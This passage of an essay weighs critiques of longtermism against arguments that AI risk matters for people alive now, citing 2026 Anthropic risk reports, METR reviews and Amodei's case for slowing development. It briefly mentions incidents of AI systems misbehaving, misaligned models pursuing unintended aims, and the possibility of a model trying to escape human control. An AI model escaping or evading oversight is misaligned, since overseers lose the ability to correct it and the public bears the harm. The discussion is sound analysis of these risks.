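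Chappell answers with a compromise, in which we have strong reasons to care about people who exist or will exist anyway, and weaker reasons to bring further good lives into existence. The weaker reasons can add up to a great deal when enough lives are at stake. He adds that someone who sees no value in new happy lives must think a future utopia no better than a lifeless rock. This is a good argument for caring whether humanity dies out, but it doesn't show that a donor should move money from malaria to extinction risk, because whether enough lives are at stake still depends on guessed numbers.

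Peter Singer doubts that the present is uniquely important and would keep the emphasis on poverty. He argues that helping people escape poverty and get an education is as likely as almost anything else to improve the outcome if we are at a turning point in history, and worth doing even if we aren't. Crary quotes him in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* but thinks he concedes far too much.

In her view, longtermism protects the institutions that cause the harm. Effective altruists and longtermists try to measure wellbeing from a detached point of view, but she argues that nobody can recognise a structural injustice without knowing the history of the institutions that produce it. People who use the detached method therefore favour remedies that leave those institutions alone, and so help reproduce the suffering they want to relieve.

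Crary's main example is climate change. MacAskill and Toby Ord discuss clean energy, geoengineering and international agreements, all of which fit within the present economic order. They rank AI and engineered pathogens above climate change because they think these are likelier to cause extinction, although warming is already killing and displacing people, many of them in groups with long histories of oppression. Crary suspects that longtermists put AI first partly because it looks like a problem they can treat with the tools they have. She calls the suspected fraud of donors such as Bankman-Fried "a sideshow" compared with all this.

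Chappell answers similar charges from a collection of essays that she co-edited. He argues that if the total evidence suggests working for systemic change would do more good than the alternatives, EA's principles recommend it, and if not, the critics have no grounds for preferring it. He also sees no reason why the harms of racism should be harder to estimate than the harm of human extinction, which longtermists routinely estimate.

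That is a sound defence of the principle, but it is less effective against Crary's worry about what people who apply it will notice, since a donor can't weigh evidence that nobody has paid anyone to collect. Chappell sets such questions about the actual movement aside as sociology. Crary makes a strong case that ranking dangers by their chance of causing extinction plays down enormous harms, but she doesn't explain how social movements would stop an engineered pandemic.

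The last objection concerns longtermism's appeal to billionaires. Crary argues that longtermism lets them see themselves as saviours of the world instead of beneficiaries of an unjust economy, and that tax exemptions for charities remove money that voters could have directed. Chappell replies that while billionaires exist, it is better that they give effectively, and that one can campaign for a more equal society at the same time. He also does not think the support of someone like Elon Musk counts against an idea.

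He explicitly leaves out whether reliance on a few rich funders distorts EA's organisations, the part of the objection that FTX made hard to ignore. Longtermist projects are more exposed to this distortion than health charities. A donor to a malaria programme may learn within a few years that it isn't working, but no donor will ever learn how a project affected 10¹⁵ future people, so there is less evidence to test a rich donor's preferences against.

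### AI risk without the far future

If the calculation includes only the roughly eight billion people alive today, the illustrative grant's one-in-a-billion cut in extinction risk saves about eight lives in expectation, compared with 200 through global health. To match the health charity, the grant would have to cut the risk by one in 40 million.

A large and imminent danger could make that plausible. Suppose, again for illustration, that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade. A $1 billion safety programme would match the same spending on global health if it lowered that chance from 10% to 9.9975%, assuming that $5,000 still saved a life at that scale. This is another guess, but it doesn't depend on any view about space settlement or the next million years. Chappell notes an argument by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley that reducing catastrophic risks is probably worth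 the cost even if only people now alive count. In 2023, the release of GPT-4 led Plant to call AGI "a very present concern" that longtermism wasn't needed to justify.

By late 2026 the leading AI companies were making the case largely in those terms. In September, Cotra wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing some training to improve safety after a wave of incidents in which AI systems misbehaved. Some researchers and industry leaders had come to think the risk of losing control of AI was urgent enough to justify slowing development soon. Cotra called the science of that risk "nascent", because nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control.

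One of those leaders is Anthropic's chief executive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) bases his case on cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, dangers that would fall on people alive now. He rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but wants companies to slow down enough to develop it safely. He proposes laws to require risk assessments, audits and evaluators embedded in the companies, and to limit how fast AI can improve itself and how fast the most capable models advance. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to a passage by Amodei that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. The company lost time in a close race, so the delay is better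 evidence of real concern than an essay alone.

The evidence about existing models is less alarming. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rated the risk from misaligned models, those that pursue aims their developers didn't intend, as low, up from very low. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed that conclusion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They tended to agree that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They had much less confidence in the company's safeguards and alignment training. If they are right, the main reason for considering the risk low will disappear as models become more capable.

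METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. This gives people with no interest in the distant future a reason to pay for better safeguards, though it doesn't establish a 10% chance of extinction or any other figure.

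Some critics still trace AI safety to longtermism. Crary described research on misaligned AI as longtermists putting their priorities into practice, and in 2026 Jacob Davis of Jacobin counted AI safety grants under long-term and existential risks. Much of the field's money does trace to longtermism. Open Philanthropy made longtermism one of its main causes, and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, helped found a centre for the study of existential risk at Cambridge. Amodei gives a different history of his own interest. He was a biologist who entered AI in 2014 hoping to speed up medical research, and by 2016 he was working on AI's risks. The source of the field's money doesn't affect whether the models are dangerous.

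Longtermism still affects how long it is worth delaying AI. Suppose AI could prevent six million deaths a year through better medicine. If only the eight billion people now alive count, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk of extinction by at least 0.075 percentage points. If 10¹⁵ future people count as well, a cut of six in a billion is enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement, and he wants a pause as soon as possible. Someone who cares only about people alive today could agree with him if the danger is large, but would want to resume development much sooner than a longtermist once the danger had become small.

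If the danger from AI is near, two of the objections from 2022 are weaker. Concern about AI no longer has to rest on tiny probabilities, although the chance that any one grant prevents a catastrophe may still be tiny. It also does not neglect people alive today, since they would be the victims, but a donor must still choose between reducing that risk to them and saving children who would otherwise die of malaria this year.

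Crary's complaint about institutions is as strong as before. The companies that build the technology also hold most of the evidence about its dangers, and their evaluators depend on them for access. METR could state its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. The objection to billionaires still applies too, because the people growing rich from AI may become the main funders of work on its risks.
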